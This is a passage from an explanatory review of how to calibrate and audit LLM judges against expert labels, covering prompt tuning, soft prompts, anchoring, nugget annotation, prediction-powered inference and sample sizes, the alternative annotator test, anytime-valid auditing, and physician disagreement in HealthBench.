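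The researchers labelled 540 sentences for tuning the prompt. Most sentences were good, so a random sample would have contained few faults, and they used a first round of judge scores to pick a more varied one. Before labelling, they hid those scores and the names of the models that had written the sentences. The four annotators agreed on guidelines, discussed unclear cases and added their decisions to the guidelines. At the end, they reviewed all their scores against the finished guidelines, which is a sensible response to criteria drift. They labelled another 108 sentences only after they had stopped changing the prompt.

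They revised the prompt with DeepSeek V4 Pro Preview as the judge. They then ran the final version on several models and measured how well the scores agreed with their own labels, using quadratic weighted kappa.

| Judge | Tuning set (540) | Held-out set (108) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, low reasoning effort | 0.776 | 0.755 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, high reasoning effort | 0.744 | 0.739 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.712 | 0.711 |
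| GPT-5.6 Sol, low reasoning effort | 0.700 | 0.750 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro Preview | 0.555 | 0.350 |

DeepSeek did much worse on the held-out sentences, but the other models held steady or improved, so the sentences were probably not harder in general. Kochelka and colleagues suspect overfitting, which is plausible because they had tuned the prompt on DeepSeek's mistakes.

The choice of judge would have changed the study's main result. The researchers tested whether LLMs are less faithful to facts that contradict what they learned in training, such as a wrong date for a famous battle. Sentences based on false facts scored 0.177 points lower than those based on true ones when DeepSeek was the judge, but only 0.049 points lower when Kimi K3 was.

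The labels have weaknesses. The researchers annotated the sentences themselves, and each sentence has only one final label. None of the annotators spoke Upper Sorbian, though they could check facts in it because it resembles Czech and Slovak. The researchers also chose Kimi K3 partly for its steady held-out result, which may make that result look slightly better than it is. But the order of work is easy to copy, and a hospital could follow it with far fewer items.

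### Labelled examples in the prompt

Adding corrected cases to the prompt is quick because nobody has to work out a rule. Two EvalGen users wanted to do this with the outputs they had marked.

In *Designing a Robust LLM-Based Evaluation System for Agentic AI in Drug Discovery*, Granqvist, Mercado and Genheden (2026) tried revising a judge's prompt from expert corrections. The judge evaluated ChatInvent, an assistant that helps chemists at the drug company AstraZeneca design molecules and plan how to make them. Five researchers in AI for chemistry scored the assistant's answers to 30 questions for completeness, relevance, clarity of structure and whether the assistant stayed within its intended scope. Each score was 0, 0.5 or 1, and the majority vote served as the reference label.

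The researchers took examples for the prompt from 20 of the questions and tested the judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, on the other ten. A score that matched the experts' counted as 1, a score half a step away as 0.5 and the opposite score as 0. The average rose from 0.800 to 0.862 with the examples.

Ten questions with four scores each give 40 scores, so the gain of 0.062 amounts to 2.5 points, or five moves of half a step. Two questions could account for all of it. At best, five scores moved closer to the experts' and none moved away. If the examples had no real effect and each change was equally likely to go either way, all five would be improvements one time in 32. But the same gain could also come from eight scores that improved and three that got worse, and at least eight of the 11 would be improvements by luck about one time in nine. Scores on the same question also tend to change together, which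 weakens the evidence further. The examples may well have helped, but ten questions are too few to establish this.

The starting value of 0.800 is also odd. Granqvist and colleagues found that the judge without examples differed from the experts on 16 of 120 scores across all 30 questions, each time by one step, which would give an average of about 0.93. Either nearly all the disagreements fell on the ten test questions, or the two comparisons used different procedures.

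Examples can also leave it unclear what the judge should learn from them. In seven cases, the judge scored completeness lower than the experts did, four times because a table lacked a column that the written criteria called for. Two of the experts' comments mentioned the missing column, but the experts still marked those answers as complete, apparently because they were useful enough. An example of such an answer with full marks could teach the judge that this column is optional or that missing information in general is acceptable, whereas writing a rule would have required the experts to specify which they meant.

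Examples also cannot show errors that the sample does not contain. The experts' majority votes included no negative examples for relevance or clarity. On scope, the experts read the rubric so differently that one marked only 1 answer as falling short and another marked 13. A majority vote reduces their ratings of each answer to a single label, so the judge learns from the labels as if the experts had agreed.

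### Automatic prompt search

A program can also write many versions of a prompt, test each on labelled items and keep the best. *PromptOps* (Kleinkop, Janusko and colleagues, 2026) compared several such methods for a judge that stays in use while new labels arrive. The data came from German and English shopping-chatbot conversations that people had rated from 1 to 5 for bias, toxicity and personalisation.

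In rubric rewriting, the easiest of the methods to follow, a stronger LLM reads recent items with their human scores and writes twelve new rubrics, six from scratch and six as revisions of the current one. The judge scores the same batch of items with each new rubric and the current one, and the program keeps the rubric whose scores come closest to the human scores. Other methods search for the best combination of worked examples, or revise the instructions after analysing the judge's errors.

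Each run covered 500 chatbot replies, with up to six prompt revisions on a fixed schedule. A revision could draw only on replies that the judge had already scored, so each new prompt was tested on replies not used to write it. In some runs, the researchers abruptly changed the mix of low and high human scores after reply 214 to simulate a change in the judge's inputs.

Rewriting the rubric can reduce a judge's error, but the improvement can disappear when the replies change. When low-scoring replies came first, one version of rubric rewriting with GPT-5.4-nano as the judge had an average error 58 percent below the original prompt's just before the replies changed. Right after the change, its error was 12 percent above the original prompt's. The new rubric had probably become too specialised to the earlier replies, although Kleinkop and colleagues note that they did not prove this. After the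 remaining revisions, the error was 25 percent below the original prompt's. Choosing better examples for the same judge cut the error by only about 10 percent before the change, but the error was still 5 percent below the original prompt's right after it.

In a small follow-up, the program revised the prompt whenever the average error over the last 20 replies reached 0.4, instead of waiting for the next scheduled date. With rubric rewriting, this lowered the overall error from 0.53 to 0.47 points on the five-point scale.

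Kleinkop and colleagues describe their feedback as "oracle-like". The program immediately received the average of several human ratings for every reply. Real feedback would be incomplete, late and sometimes disputed. If the hospital's physicians reviewed one discharge summary in fifty, for example, collecting 20 labels would take 1,000 summaries, and the judge could make errors for weeks before the program detected them. The results show that automatic revision can work when good labels are plentiful, but experts' labels rarely are. Kleinkop and colleagues' design also allows for written feedback, but their experiments used only scores, so they did not test whether a search could make good use of reasons like the physician's note about naproxen.

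### Soft prompts

Before an LLM processes a text, it turns each token (a word or part of a word) into a vector, which is a long list of numbers. A soft prompt is a set of extra vectors placed in front of the text. They need not correspond to any real words. Training adjusts them until the judge's scores come close to the human scores, while the model's weights stay the same. With *P* for the extra vectors, *x* for the text and *y* for the human score, training looks for the *P* that minimises

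−log *p*(*y* | *P*, *x*),

added up over all the training items. This quantity is small when the judge gives the human score a high probability.

Janusko, Kleinkop and colleagues (2026), in *Parameter-Efficient Adaptation of LLM Judges to Human Annotation Policy*, trained soft prompts of 32 vectors for four small open models. They used 9,615 chatbot replies from the same collection for training and 1,941 for testing, each rated by three people. All four models agreed more closely with the human ratings on all three qualities when given the soft prompts than when given a short written rubric. With soft prompts, the 9-billion-parameter model Qwen 3.5 also did better on all three qualities than two GPT models that had only the rubric.

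Part of this success came from a weak starting point. On toxicity, Llama 3.1 8B scored −0.539 with the short rubric, on an agreement measure interpreted like kappa. The score was negative partly because the model had reversed the rating scale. Using the human raters' longer written guideline raised the score to 0.644 without any training, and the soft prompt reached about 0.75. Better wording therefore accounted for most of the improvement, and the hospital should try rewording first because it is far cheaper than training a soft prompt.

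The researchers also trained two versions of each soft prompt and reported whichever did better on the test items, which inflates the results a little. On a separate collection of toxic and harmless texts, the soft prompts again improved every model, but the best score was 0.619.

The bigger drawback for an expert audit is that nobody can read a soft prompt. Qwen 3.5 9B scored at least as well when the researchers removed the written rubric and trained it with the soft prompt alone. The judge's whole standard then consisted of 32 lists of numbers. A physician could not tell from them whether the judge had learned to check for stopped drugs, and could only test it on more summaries. A soft prompt is also trained for one model, and the researchers did not test whether it works on another. A hospital that changed models would probably need to train a new soft prompt, whereas it could at least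 try its written rules on the new model the same day.

### When experts see the verdict first

All these methods depend on the quality of the corrections. In the discharge example, the physician decided before she saw the verdict, and Kochelka and colleagues hid the judge's scores from their annotators. Many evaluation tools instead show the expert the judge's verdict and have the expert decide whether it is right.

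The computer scientist Laura Dietz (2026), in *Human-in-the-Loop Nugget Annotation for Accountable LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, objects to showing reviewers the judge's verdict before they form their own opinion. People who see an answer first tend to stay close to it, an effect known as anchoring. The reviewer's approval then partly repeats the judge's verdict, especially when the reviewer is short of time. The University of New Hampshire's *How (not) to Incorporate Humans into LLM-evaluation?* cites a 2024 experiment in which people usually agreed with a system that gave its assessment first, even when the system was wrong.

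The harm grows when the corrections go back into the judge prompt. Suppose the hospital's judge wrongly passes ten summaries, and a physician who sees the verdicts corrects four and accepts the other six. The audit then counts four wrong passes instead of ten, and the six faulty summaries may end up in the prompt as physician-approved examples of good work. Testing on a held-out set will not reveal the problem if the physicians also saw the judge's verdicts when they labelled it, because its labels will contain the same kind of error.

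This objection is convincing, and the remedy, labelling first, takes little extra work. As long as the audit keeps the first decision, seeing the verdict afterwards may even help, because it can reveal something the expert overlooked.

Dietz also criticises independent labelling, which she considers safe from anchoring but too hard on the expert, because a long answer is difficult to score as a whole, experts get tired and miss details, and their criteria drift. These problems are real, but they are mostly reasons not to ask for one overall score. An expert who answers separate yes/no questions and writes a reason for each failure has an easier task and leaves a record that others can check. Three of EvalGen's nine users asked to grade each criterion separately for much the same reason.

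### Dietz's alternative

Dietz would have experts decide which pieces of information an answer should contain and leave the LLM to check whether they are there. Each piece is called a nugget. The idea is more than twenty years old in search engine research, but people used to match nuggets to answers by hand, which was expensive.

In her prototype, the expert reads several systems' answers to the same question in random order, without knowing which system wrote each one. The expert highlights important passages or takes notes, and sorts each nugget into "must have", "should have" or "avoid". An LLM helps only after this, by rewording the note as a clear question, and may not suggest nuggets of its own. The expert can then preview which answers the LLM would match to the nugget and adjust the wording if the matches look wrong. Finally, the LLM looks for every nugget in every answer and keeps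 the supporting quotations.

For the patient with the ulcer, a physician might write:

- Must have: the ward stopped naproxen.
- Should have: it did so because of the bleeding.
- Avoid: naproxen appears among the current medicines.

The judge no longer has to work out which omissions are dangerous. If it makes a mistake, anyone can compare the nugget with the summary and see whether the physician left out a fact or the judge failed to recognise it.

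The method can still be biased because experts choose nuggets after reading the systems' answers, so they may overlook a fact that every answer omits. Szymanski and colleagues recommend that experts write criteria before reading any output. Dietz argues that people struggle to list everything important without seeing examples, and the dietitians' added criteria partly support her view. For discharge summaries, a physician could write the first nuggets from the patient's record and add others after reading the summaries.

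Nuggets also need careful wording, because one that is too specific matches nothing and one that is too broad matches good and bad answers alike. The preview helps with this, but experts can also see how their nuggets rank the systems and change the weights if the ranking looks wrong. Changing the weights may correct a mistake, or it may only make the ranking match what the expert already believed. Physicians can also disagree about which facts a summary must include, and the prototype does not resolve those disagreements.

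There is little evidence so far that the prototype helps experts. Dietz describes how it works but reports no study of whether experts using it miss fewer facts, agree more often or save time.

The method's most serious limit for a hospital is that nuggets written for one question do not apply to another. The nuggets for the patient with the ulcer cannot be used to judge the next patient's summary, and writing a new list for every patient would take about as long as checking every summary. The method therefore suits a fixed set of test cases, which the hospital could reuse to compare summary-writing systems. To judge new patients' summaries, the hospital would still need general rules like the one about stopped drugs.

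## How many expert reviews an audit needs

A judge that does well on a held-out set usually goes on to score thousands of items that no expert reads. Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, criticises the common practice of using expert labels only to show that the judge agrees with people well enough, then discarding them and reporting the judge's scores alone. If the judge is too lenient, the reported scores will be too high. Kim proposes keeping the labels to correct the judge's average, and works out how many labels this takes, a number that researchers rarely justify.

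### Correcting the judge's average

Kim calls the design two-stage sampling. The LLM judge first scores every item, which costs little, and experts then score a random part of them. In its basic form, the corrected average is

judge's average over all items + average of (expert's score − judge's score) over the reviewed items.

The formula comes from prediction-powered inference, a method that Angelopoulos and colleagues published in 2023 for combining machine predictions with a smaller number of human labels. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) proves that the formula is unbiased, meaning that its errors average out to zero over many random choices of items to review, however lenient or strict the judge is.

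Suppose the clinic's chatbot has written 10,000 answers, and the judge passes 90 percent of them. Clinicians review 400 answers picked at random. They fail 40 that the judge passed and pass 8 that it failed. If a pass counts as 1 and a fail as 0, the clinician's score minus the judge's is −1 in 40 cases, +1 in 8 cases and 0 in the other 352. The average difference is (8 − 40) / 400 = −0.08, so the corrected pass rate is 0.90 − 0.08 = 0.82.

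The clinicians' labels alone would give a similar answer. If the judge also passed 90 percent of the 400, the clinicians passed 360 − 40 + 8 = 328 of them, which is again 82 percent. What the correction improves is the margin of error, which depends on how much the differences vary from one answer to the next. Their variance is

48/400 − (−0.08)² = 0.12 − 0.0064 = 0.1136,

and the 95 percent margin is 1.96 × √(0.1136/400) ≈ 0.033, or 3.3 percentage points. For the expert labels alone, the variance is 0.82 × 0.18 = 0.1476, and the margin is 1.96 × √(0.1476/400) ≈ 0.038, or 3.8 points. Clinicians working without the judge would have to review about 520 answers to reach 3.3 points, so the judge's 10,000 scores are worth about 120 reviews.

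The gain comes from correcting for chance differences between the sample and the rest of the answers. If the 400 sampled answers happened to be easier, the judge would probably pass more of them too, say 92 percent. With the same disagreements, 40 in one direction and 8 in the other, the clinicians would pass 84 percent, but the corrected rate would still be 82 percent.

A judge that disagrees with the experts less often helps more, because the differences between its verdicts and theirs vary less. In all three cases below, clinicians review 400 of 10,000 answers and would pass 82 percent if they reviewed them all.

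| Judge | Judge's pass rate | Wrong passes in 400 | Wrong fails in 400 | Corrected pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better | 84% | 10 | 2 | 82% ± 1.7 |
| As in the example | 90% | 40 | 8 | 82% ± 3.3 |
| Worse | 90% | 60 | 28 | 82% ± 4.5 |

Without a judge, the clinicians would need about 2,000 reviews to match the margin in the first row. With the worst judge, the basic formula gives a less precise estimate than the 400 expert labels alone.

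Kim's own estimator largely avoids this problem by replacing the judge's score with a prediction of the expert's score. In the original example, clinicians passed 320 of the 360 answers that the judge passed and 8 of the 40 that it failed. A pass from the judge therefore counts as 0.89 and a fail as 0.20, and the margin shrinks slightly, to 3.2 points. For the worst judge, the two values would be 0.83 and 0.70, so close that its verdicts would hardly affect the estimate. The margin would be 3.7 points instead of 4.5. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) describes a similar remedy, a weight on the judge's scores that falls towards zero when they add no information.

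Kim's estimator also allows some items a higher chance of review than others. With *m* for the predicted expert score, *y* for the actual one and π for the item's chance of review, the corrected average over *N* items is

(1/*N*) × [sum of *m* over all items + sum of (*y* − *m*)/π over the reviewed items].

In the example, every answer had a 4 percent chance of review, so each reviewed answer stands for 25. If all the chances are equal and *m* is the judge's score, the estimator reduces to the basic formula. Statisticians call it doubly robust because it remains valid if either the predictions or the chances of review are correct. The clinic sets the chances itself, so poor predictions make the estimate less precise but do not bias it. This depends on clinicians completing the reviews they receive, because if they skip long or awkward answers, the real chances differ from the planned ones.

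The correction applies only to the average. In the example, about 1,000 of the 9,000 answers the judge passed are probably unfit for patients, but the clinic still doesn't know which ones.

### From a margin of error to a number of reviews

Kim's calculation starts from *n*\*, the number of expert labels that the audit would need without a judge. The judge's usefulness enters as *R*², the share of the variation in expert scores that the judge's scores predict. Rearranging Kim's formula, the number of items that experts need to review is

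*n* = *N*(1 − *R*²) / (*N*/*n*\* − *R*²).

Kim considers an audit that would otherwise need 200 expert labels, using a judge with an *R*² of 0.7. If the judge scores 2,000 items, experts need to review only 65. If there is money for 100 reviews, 400 judge scores are enough. Additional judge scores help progressively less, because the number of reviews can't fall below *n*\*(1 − *R*²), which is 60 here. With an *R*² of 0.1, judge scores are nearly useless. In an audit that would otherwise need 100 labels, increasing the judge scores from 200 to 400 reduces the reviews only from 95 to 92.

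The clinic's judge has an *R*² of about 0.29, although it agrees with the clinicians on 88 percent of answers. The clinic would need about 1,420 expert labels without the judge, or about 1,050 with it, for a margin of error of 2 points. That reduction of about a quarter is worthwhile, but much smaller than the two thirds in Kim's example.

An *R*² of 0.7 is high for an LLM judge. For pass/fail verdicts, *R*² is roughly the square of Cohen's kappa if the judge and the experts pass similar shares of items. The judges in the psychosis study reached kappas of 0.56 to 0.75, which would correspond to an *R*² of about 0.31 to 0.56. In Kim's example, auditing a judge in that range would take 93 to 142 expert reviews instead of 65.

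The clinic also has to estimate *R*² from a small pilot before it knows how good the judge is. If it plans 65 reviews for an *R*² of 0.7 but the true value is 0.5, those reviews are equivalent to only about 126 expert labels instead of 200. Kim recommends planning with a deliberately low value or trying a range of values. With 0.5, the clinic would plan 106 reviews. Doing 41 more reviews seems reasonable to avoid having to trust the pilot.

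*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* cites earlier work in which prediction-powered inference with very few labels sometimes did worse than expert labels alone. The paper's software, evalstats, therefore requires at least 15 labelled items, which is a bare minimum. If a judge wrongly passes one answer in ten, a random sample of 15 answers will contain none of these errors about one time in five, and the audit will then find nothing to correct.

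Even a large audit can miss rare errors. If one answer in 200 is dangerous and the judge passes it, a random sample of 400 answers has about a 13 percent chance of including none of these errors. An audit can therefore give a precise pass rate and still be a poor safety check. A clinic worried about a particular danger would need extra reviews of the kinds of question likely to involve it.

### Where to put the reviews

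LLM judges often predict experts' scores well on some questions and badly on others. Kim cites a study of empathic communication in which weighted kappa between experts and LLMs ranged from 0.17 to 0.86 across 21 aspects of a conversation. Expert reviews are more useful where the judge predicts badly, because elsewhere the expert mostly confirms a score the clinic could have guessed.

Kim gives an example with two groups of 500 items. The judge's *R*² is 0.8 in the first group and 0.3 in the second, and the audit has to be as precise as one with 200 expert labels. This takes at least 94 reviews, 33 from the first group and 61 from the second. The auditor then has to weight the reviews, because each one from the first group stands for about 15 items and each one from the second for about 8. A simple average of all 94 would give the second group too much influence.

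By Kim's formula, reviewing both groups at the same rate would take about 101 reviews, so the best split saves only seven. In the cases Kim tried, the saving reached 12.9 percent when *R*² was 0.8 in one group and 0.1 in the other, but was barely 2 percent when the values were 0.6 and 0.3. A bad split can add far more reviews than the best split saves. For example, taking 150 from the well-predicted group and 45 from the other requires 195 reviews for the same precision. Unless the clinic has good evidence about where its judge is weak, sampling both groups at the same rate is safer.

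Whatever the split, the audit must choose items at random within each group and give every item some chance of expert review. Confidence routing in grading breaks this rule if nobody reviews the items the judge is confident about, because any errors in them stay in the average. In *AURA*, Zhang, Hung and colleagues (2026) send uncertain verdicts to people first, but they warn that sorting verdicts into reliable and doubtful ones can preserve a judge's bias if it relies on that judge.

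In *Metric Match*, Unell, Boneh and colleagues (2026) argue against choosing the items for human review purely at random. To estimate how closely a judge's scores correlate with human scores, they draw 20 random samples from the collection and measure how closely the judge agrees with other LLMs on each. People then label only the sample where that agreement is closest to its level across the whole collection. Compared with labeling a single random sample, this reduced the average error by 18.7 percent and the number of annotations needed by 32.5 percent. On one medical dataset, it would save up to $1,041.67 in expert time.

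Unell and colleagues give up an unbiased estimate in return for a smaller total error. That can be a good trade when the budget covers only a few dozen labels. But the method relies on agreement between LLMs as a guide to their agreement with people, so it can't detect a mistake that all the LLMs share when it chooses the sample. A clinic that has to defend its figure to a regulator would probably do better with a random sample.

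### Reviewing only flagged items

An audit can give experts only the items that the judge has flagged, because these seem most likely to contain a problem. *Counsel* (Pisupati, Broomfield and colleagues, 2026) used this approach to build a dataset. Its LLM judges checked each step taken by AI agents, which are systems that use software tools to carry out tasks. Some of the agents served simulated customers, and others analysed data. Three experienced data scientists then reviewed the judges' criticisms, but only in runs where a judge had flagged at least one error.

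Of the 1,131 flags, the annotators called 555 "spot on". In another 289, the judge had found a real error but explained it badly, and in 287 there was no error to flag. About three quarters of the flags therefore pointed to a real error. This figure measures precision, the share of flags that are right, but not recall, the share of all errors that the judge finds.

Suppose two judges each raise 100 flags, 80 of them correct. If the agents checked by the first judge made 100 errors and those checked by the second made 880, the first judge found 80 percent of the errors and the second found 9 percent. Annotators who saw only the flags would rate the two judges the same.

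Pisupati and colleagues acknowledge this limit and chose the design to save time. Reviewing the flags in a single run already took 20 to 30 minutes, and searching for unflagged errors would have taken longer. Their data still allow some comparison between judges. On the data-analysis tasks, GPT-OSS-120B, set to reason at length, raised 33 flags that the annotators called spot on, and Qwen3 raised 19. GPT-OSS-120B evidently found more errors, but the number that both models missed is unknown.

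In the clinic, reviewing only the answers the judge failed would move the estimated pass rate further from the true rate. The judge fails 1,000 of the 10,000 answers, and going by the random sample, clinicians would pass about 200 of those. Correcting these 200 mistakes would raise the pass rate from 90 to 92 percent, although the true rate is about 82. The clinicians would miss the roughly 1,000 bad answers that the judge had passed.

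Conversely, an audit that reviews only passes misses wrong rejections. A recruiter who checks only the applicants an LLM judge shortlisted, for example, will not find a good applicant it rejected.

### The alternative annotator test

Kim's method uses expert labels throughout the audit. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) uses them to decide whether an LLM may replace human annotators altogether. The test needs at least three annotators and 50 to 100 randomly chosen items.

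The test leaves out one annotator at a time and compares that person and the LLM with the remaining annotators. Suppose two of three physicians pass an answer and the third, who is left out, fails it. If the LLM passes the answer, it agrees with the other two physicians, and the item counts as a success for the LLM only. If the LLM also fails the answer, the item counts as a success for both the LLM and the third physician.

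The analyst then calculates how often the LLM does at least as well as the person left out, and how often that person does at least as well as the LLM. Because human labels cost more, the test subtracts an allowance, ε, from the human share before comparing the two. Suppose the LLM does at least as well on 95 of 100 items and the physician on 96. With an ε of 0.1, the LLM's 0.95 has to be significantly higher than 0.96 − 0.1 = 0.86, which it is, so the LLM counts as beating the physician even though the physician did slightly better.

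Calderon and colleagues repeat this for each annotator, adjust for the number of comparisons, and calculate the winning rate, which is the share of annotators the LLM beats. They consider the replacement justified if the rate is at least 0.5, so with three annotators the LLM has to beat at least two. Closed models of the time, such as GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5, passed the test on eight of the ten datasets.

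Using this test is much better than declaring a kappa of 0.6 good enough. The test takes account of disagreement between people, so it does not require an LLM to match a physician more closely than other physicians do. It also gives a clear decision, which an organisation choosing between annotators and an LLM needs.

But passing the test doesn't make the LLM's average correct. The clinic's judge disagreed with the clinicians on 12 percent of answers. If the clinicians disagreed with each other equally often, the judge could pass the test even though the share of answers it marks as passing is eight points too high. Most of the judge's errors are wrong passes, while the clinicians' disagreements might go in both directions and largely cancel out. Calderon and colleagues treat correcting an estimate as a separate statistical question.

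A judge that fails the test can still be useful for Kim's purpose. Even a modest *R*² reduces the number of expert reviews needed, and the remaining expert labels correct the bias. A clinic that wants to know how safe its chatbot is would find it hard to justify dropping those labels after a single test.

Kim's method has a weakness that the alternative annotator test partly avoids. Kim's method assumes one expert per item and treats that expert's score as correct, so it offers no way to handle disagreement between experts. The margin of 3.3 points covers only sampling error. If the clinician who did the reviews is unusually strict, the corrected pass rate will be too low, and more reviews by the same person will not reveal the error.

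### Auditing continuously

A clinic with a working chatbot will probably check the results as they arrive and stop reviewing once they look precise enough. This makes an ordinary margin of error less reliable, because it assumes a single look at a planned time. Someone who looks every week has many chances to stop when the estimate looks better than it should by chance.

*Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (Gao, Hu and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for this situation, called AAELI. LLM judges score each item as it arrives, and the program assigns the item a chance of human review. All items start with the same chance. After an initial period, the program uses the labels collected so far to predict which items' human verdicts will be hardest to predict, and gives those items a higher chance. No item's chance falls below a fixed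 minimum, which was 5 percent in most of the tests. The estimate weights each reviewed item according to its chance of review, as Kim's does.

The program finds the range of plausible pass rates by, in effect, betting against each possible rate, starting with a stake of 1. It rules out a rate once the stake against it reaches 20. If the true rate is 85 percent, the bets against 85 percent are fair, so that stake has at most a 5 percent chance of ever reaching 20. Because this limit holds over the whole audit, the clinic can check the results as often as it likes and stop at any time.

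Gao and colleagues tested the method on simulated streams of 10,000 items with three judges, repeating the simulation 500 times. AAELI needed 620 human labels on average to narrow the range to 10 points, or about ±5, while the four other methods needed between 734 and 1,121.

They then made the judges worse in three separate ways:

- In the first test, all three judges were too generous. An item that deserved a 50 percent chance of passing would get about 82 percent.
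- In the second, the judges mostly made the same mistakes, with a correlation between their errors of about 0.82 instead of 0.16.
- In the third, all three judges failed together on about 8 percent of items, where they responded in the wrong direction to a hidden factor that affected the human verdict.

In all three tests, the range still contained the true average at least as often as guaranteed, and AAELI still needed the fewest labels. The guarantee comes from the random reviews, so it holds even if the judges are inaccurate or not independent. Bad judges only increase the number of expert reviews needed. But the guarantee covers only the average, so it doesn't help the people whose cases fall in the 8 percent.

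The simulations also tested two popular ways of choosing which items people review. Choosing items on which the judges were unsure worked about as well as giving every item the same chance of review, and choosing items on which the judges disagreed worked much worse. A judge's doubt is evidently not a reliable sign that a human verdict is hard to predict. AAELI's learned rule needed only about 10 percent fewer labels than giving every item an equal chance, so most of the benefit is available without it.

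An audit that can stop at any time needs more labels to reach the same precision. In the same simulated population, about 500 labels gave a range of 7 points when the researchers looked only once, at the end, while the version that allows constant checking needed 620 labels for a range of 10 points. A school that audits its essay judge once a year has little reason to collect the extra labels.

On real data, Gao and colleagues used AAELI to estimate how often DeepSeek-V4-Pro agreed with people's preferences between chatbot answers. AAELI needed about 870 labels to narrow the estimate to a range of 10 points, while the best competing method needed about 1,100. They also tested AAELI on news articles and headlines, but not on grades, job applications or medical answers.

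The method assumes that the human labels contain no errors and that the stream of items does not change. The second assumption fits a continuous audit poorly, since one reason to keep auditing is to notice change. If the clinic updates its chatbot after 8,000 answers and the new version is worse, a running average will still include the earlier, better answers, which will hide part of the decline. To notice the decline, the clinic would have to compare recent reviews with older ones.

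## Physicians and the model grader in HealthBench

An audit that treats one expert's label as correct assumes that a second expert would probably have given the same label. HealthBench, OpenAI's 2025 test of how well LLMs answer health questions, can be used to check this assumption because at least two physicians graded each answer against the same criterion. They disagreed in more than a fifth of cases. The model grader agreed with physicians about as well as they agreed with each other. Whether this is reassuring or worrying depends on why the physicians disagreed.

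### How HealthBench scores an answer

Each item in HealthBench is a conversation that ends with a message from the user, and the LLM under test writes the reply. Physicians wrote the criteria for judging replies and gave each criterion between −10 and +10 points, with negative points for errors and dangerous advice. The judge is a second LLM, called the grader. It reads the conversation, the reply and one criterion at a time, and decides whether the reply meets that criterion.

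Suppose a user describes sudden chest pain, and physicians have written these four criteria. The example is invented.

| Criterion | Points |
|---|---|
| Tells the user to call an ambulance | +9 |
| Tells the user not to drive to the hospital | +5 |
| Asks whether the pain spreads to the arm or jaw | +4 |
| Suggests waiting to see whether the pain passes | −8 |

A reply's score is the total points for the criteria it meets, divided by the total positive points available, here 18. A reply that recommends an ambulance and warns against driving scores 14/18, or 0.78. If it also suggests waiting, it scores 6/18, or 0.33. A grader that missed the suggestion to wait would more than double the score of a dangerous reply.

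To test the grader, OpenAI had 186 physicians do the same task, marking whether replies met criteria drawn from a set of 34 that apply to many conversations. In *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) reanalysed the resulting 60,896 grades, which cover 29,511 cases, each consisting of one reply checked against one criterion.

### The grader's macro-F1

OpenAI measured the grader's agreement with physicians by macro-F1. For each of the two labels, "met" and "not met", the F1 is

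F1 = 2 × (cases where both chose the label) / (cases where the grader chose it + cases where the physician chose it).

Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for passes and fails, so the rarer label counts as much as the common one. In the invented clinic table from the first section, the judge passed 90 answers, the clinician passed 85, and both passed 80. The F1 for passes is 2 × 80/(90 + 85) = 0.91. The judge failed 10, the clinician failed 15, and both failed 5, so the F1 for fails is 2 × 5/(10 + 15) = 0.40. The macro-F1 is 0.66, which reflects the judge's weakness on bad answers much better than its 85 percent agreement does. A judge that passed everything would score 0.46.

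The HealthBench grader, OpenAI's GPT-4.1, had a macro-F1 of 0.709 when compared with physicians. Physicians compared with other physicians scored between 0.57 and 0.73, depending on the theme of the conversation. The grader's score is an average over all themes, so it doesn't show whether the grader did better or worse than physicians on any one theme.

Borgohain and Mariathas argue that the grader's macro-F1 of 0.709 mostly reflects disagreement among the physicians and should not count as a weakness of the model. A rough calculation from their figures partly supports them. Suppose two physicians each mark 77 percent of cases as met and disagree on 22 percent, roughly as in HealthBench. Their macro-F1 with each other would be about 0.69, almost the same as the grader's. Their Cohen's kappa would be about 0.38, well below the usual minimum of 0.60.

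But a grader could in principle do better than another physician by learning to give the grade most physicians would give. How much better depends on how physicians' disagreement is distributed across cases. If every physician is equally likely to depart from the majority on every case, a grader that always gave the majority grade would match a single physician about 87 percent of the time and reach a macro-F1 of about 0.79. If physicians are instead evenly split on some cases and unanimous on the rest, no grader could match a single physician more than 78 percent of the time. HealthBench's data can't show which is closer to the truth, because 94 percent of its cases have only two grades. The claim that the grader has reached its ceiling is therefore plausible but unproven.

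Macro-F1, like kappa, does not show whether the grader is too generous or too strict, which matters because HealthBench deducts points for dangerous advice.

### What divides physicians

Physicians disagreed on 22.5 percent of cases. Borgohain and Mariathas grouped the criteria into seven clusters and found that disagreement was highest, at 30.0 percent, for criteria about seeking context, or getting needed information about the user. The rate was next highest for criteria on emergency referrals, at 25.8 percent, and lowest for criteria on hedging, or expressing the right degree of uncertainty, at 19.2 percent. These differences are fairly small, so removing the cluster with the highest rate would leave most of the disagreement.

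Physicians disagreed slightly more on criteria that require a value judgment than on criteria about a fact or a procedure. This difference explained only about 1 percent of the variation in disagreement, and the three LLMs that classified the criteria by their wording agreed with each other only moderately. No two of the 26 medical specialties differed significantly in how often physicians disagreed.

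Each physician's overall strictness or leniency also explained surprisingly little of the variation in grades (2.4 percent), and removing the votes of the seven most unusual graders lowered disagreement by only 0.06 percentage points. By contrast, some of the three psychiatrists studied by Jafari and colleagues were consistently stricter than others. A grader's general strictness probably affects a yes/no answer about one criterion less than it affects an overall score. Physicians still disagreed on the yes/no questions, though, so breaking a rubric into small questions solves only part of the problem.

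Which criterion the physicians were applying explained another 15.8 percent of the variation in grades. The remaining 81.8 percent, the paper's headline result, includes both disagreement between physicians and real differences between replies, because the statistical model does not separate the replies that meet a criterion from those that fail it. Borgohain and Mariathas describe this remainder as noise, mostly physicians' differing reactions to particular cases. If two physicians disagree on 22 percent of cases, disagreement accounts for about 60 percent of the variation in grades. That leaves more than 20 of the 81.8 points for differences in quality that physicians agree on. Disagreement over particular cases is still by far the largest component, but it is smaller than the headline result suggests.

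Some of the disagreement may come from physicians who would grade the same case differently a second time. Nobody in HealthBench graded the same case twice, so the data can't show how often this would happen. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study of pathologists who reread breast biopsies they had read before. For atypia, an abnormality that is hard to classify, they repeated their first diagnosis 53 percent of the time.

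Missing information is the best clue to the rest. For part of the data, a separate group of physicians had classified the kind of uncertainty in each question.

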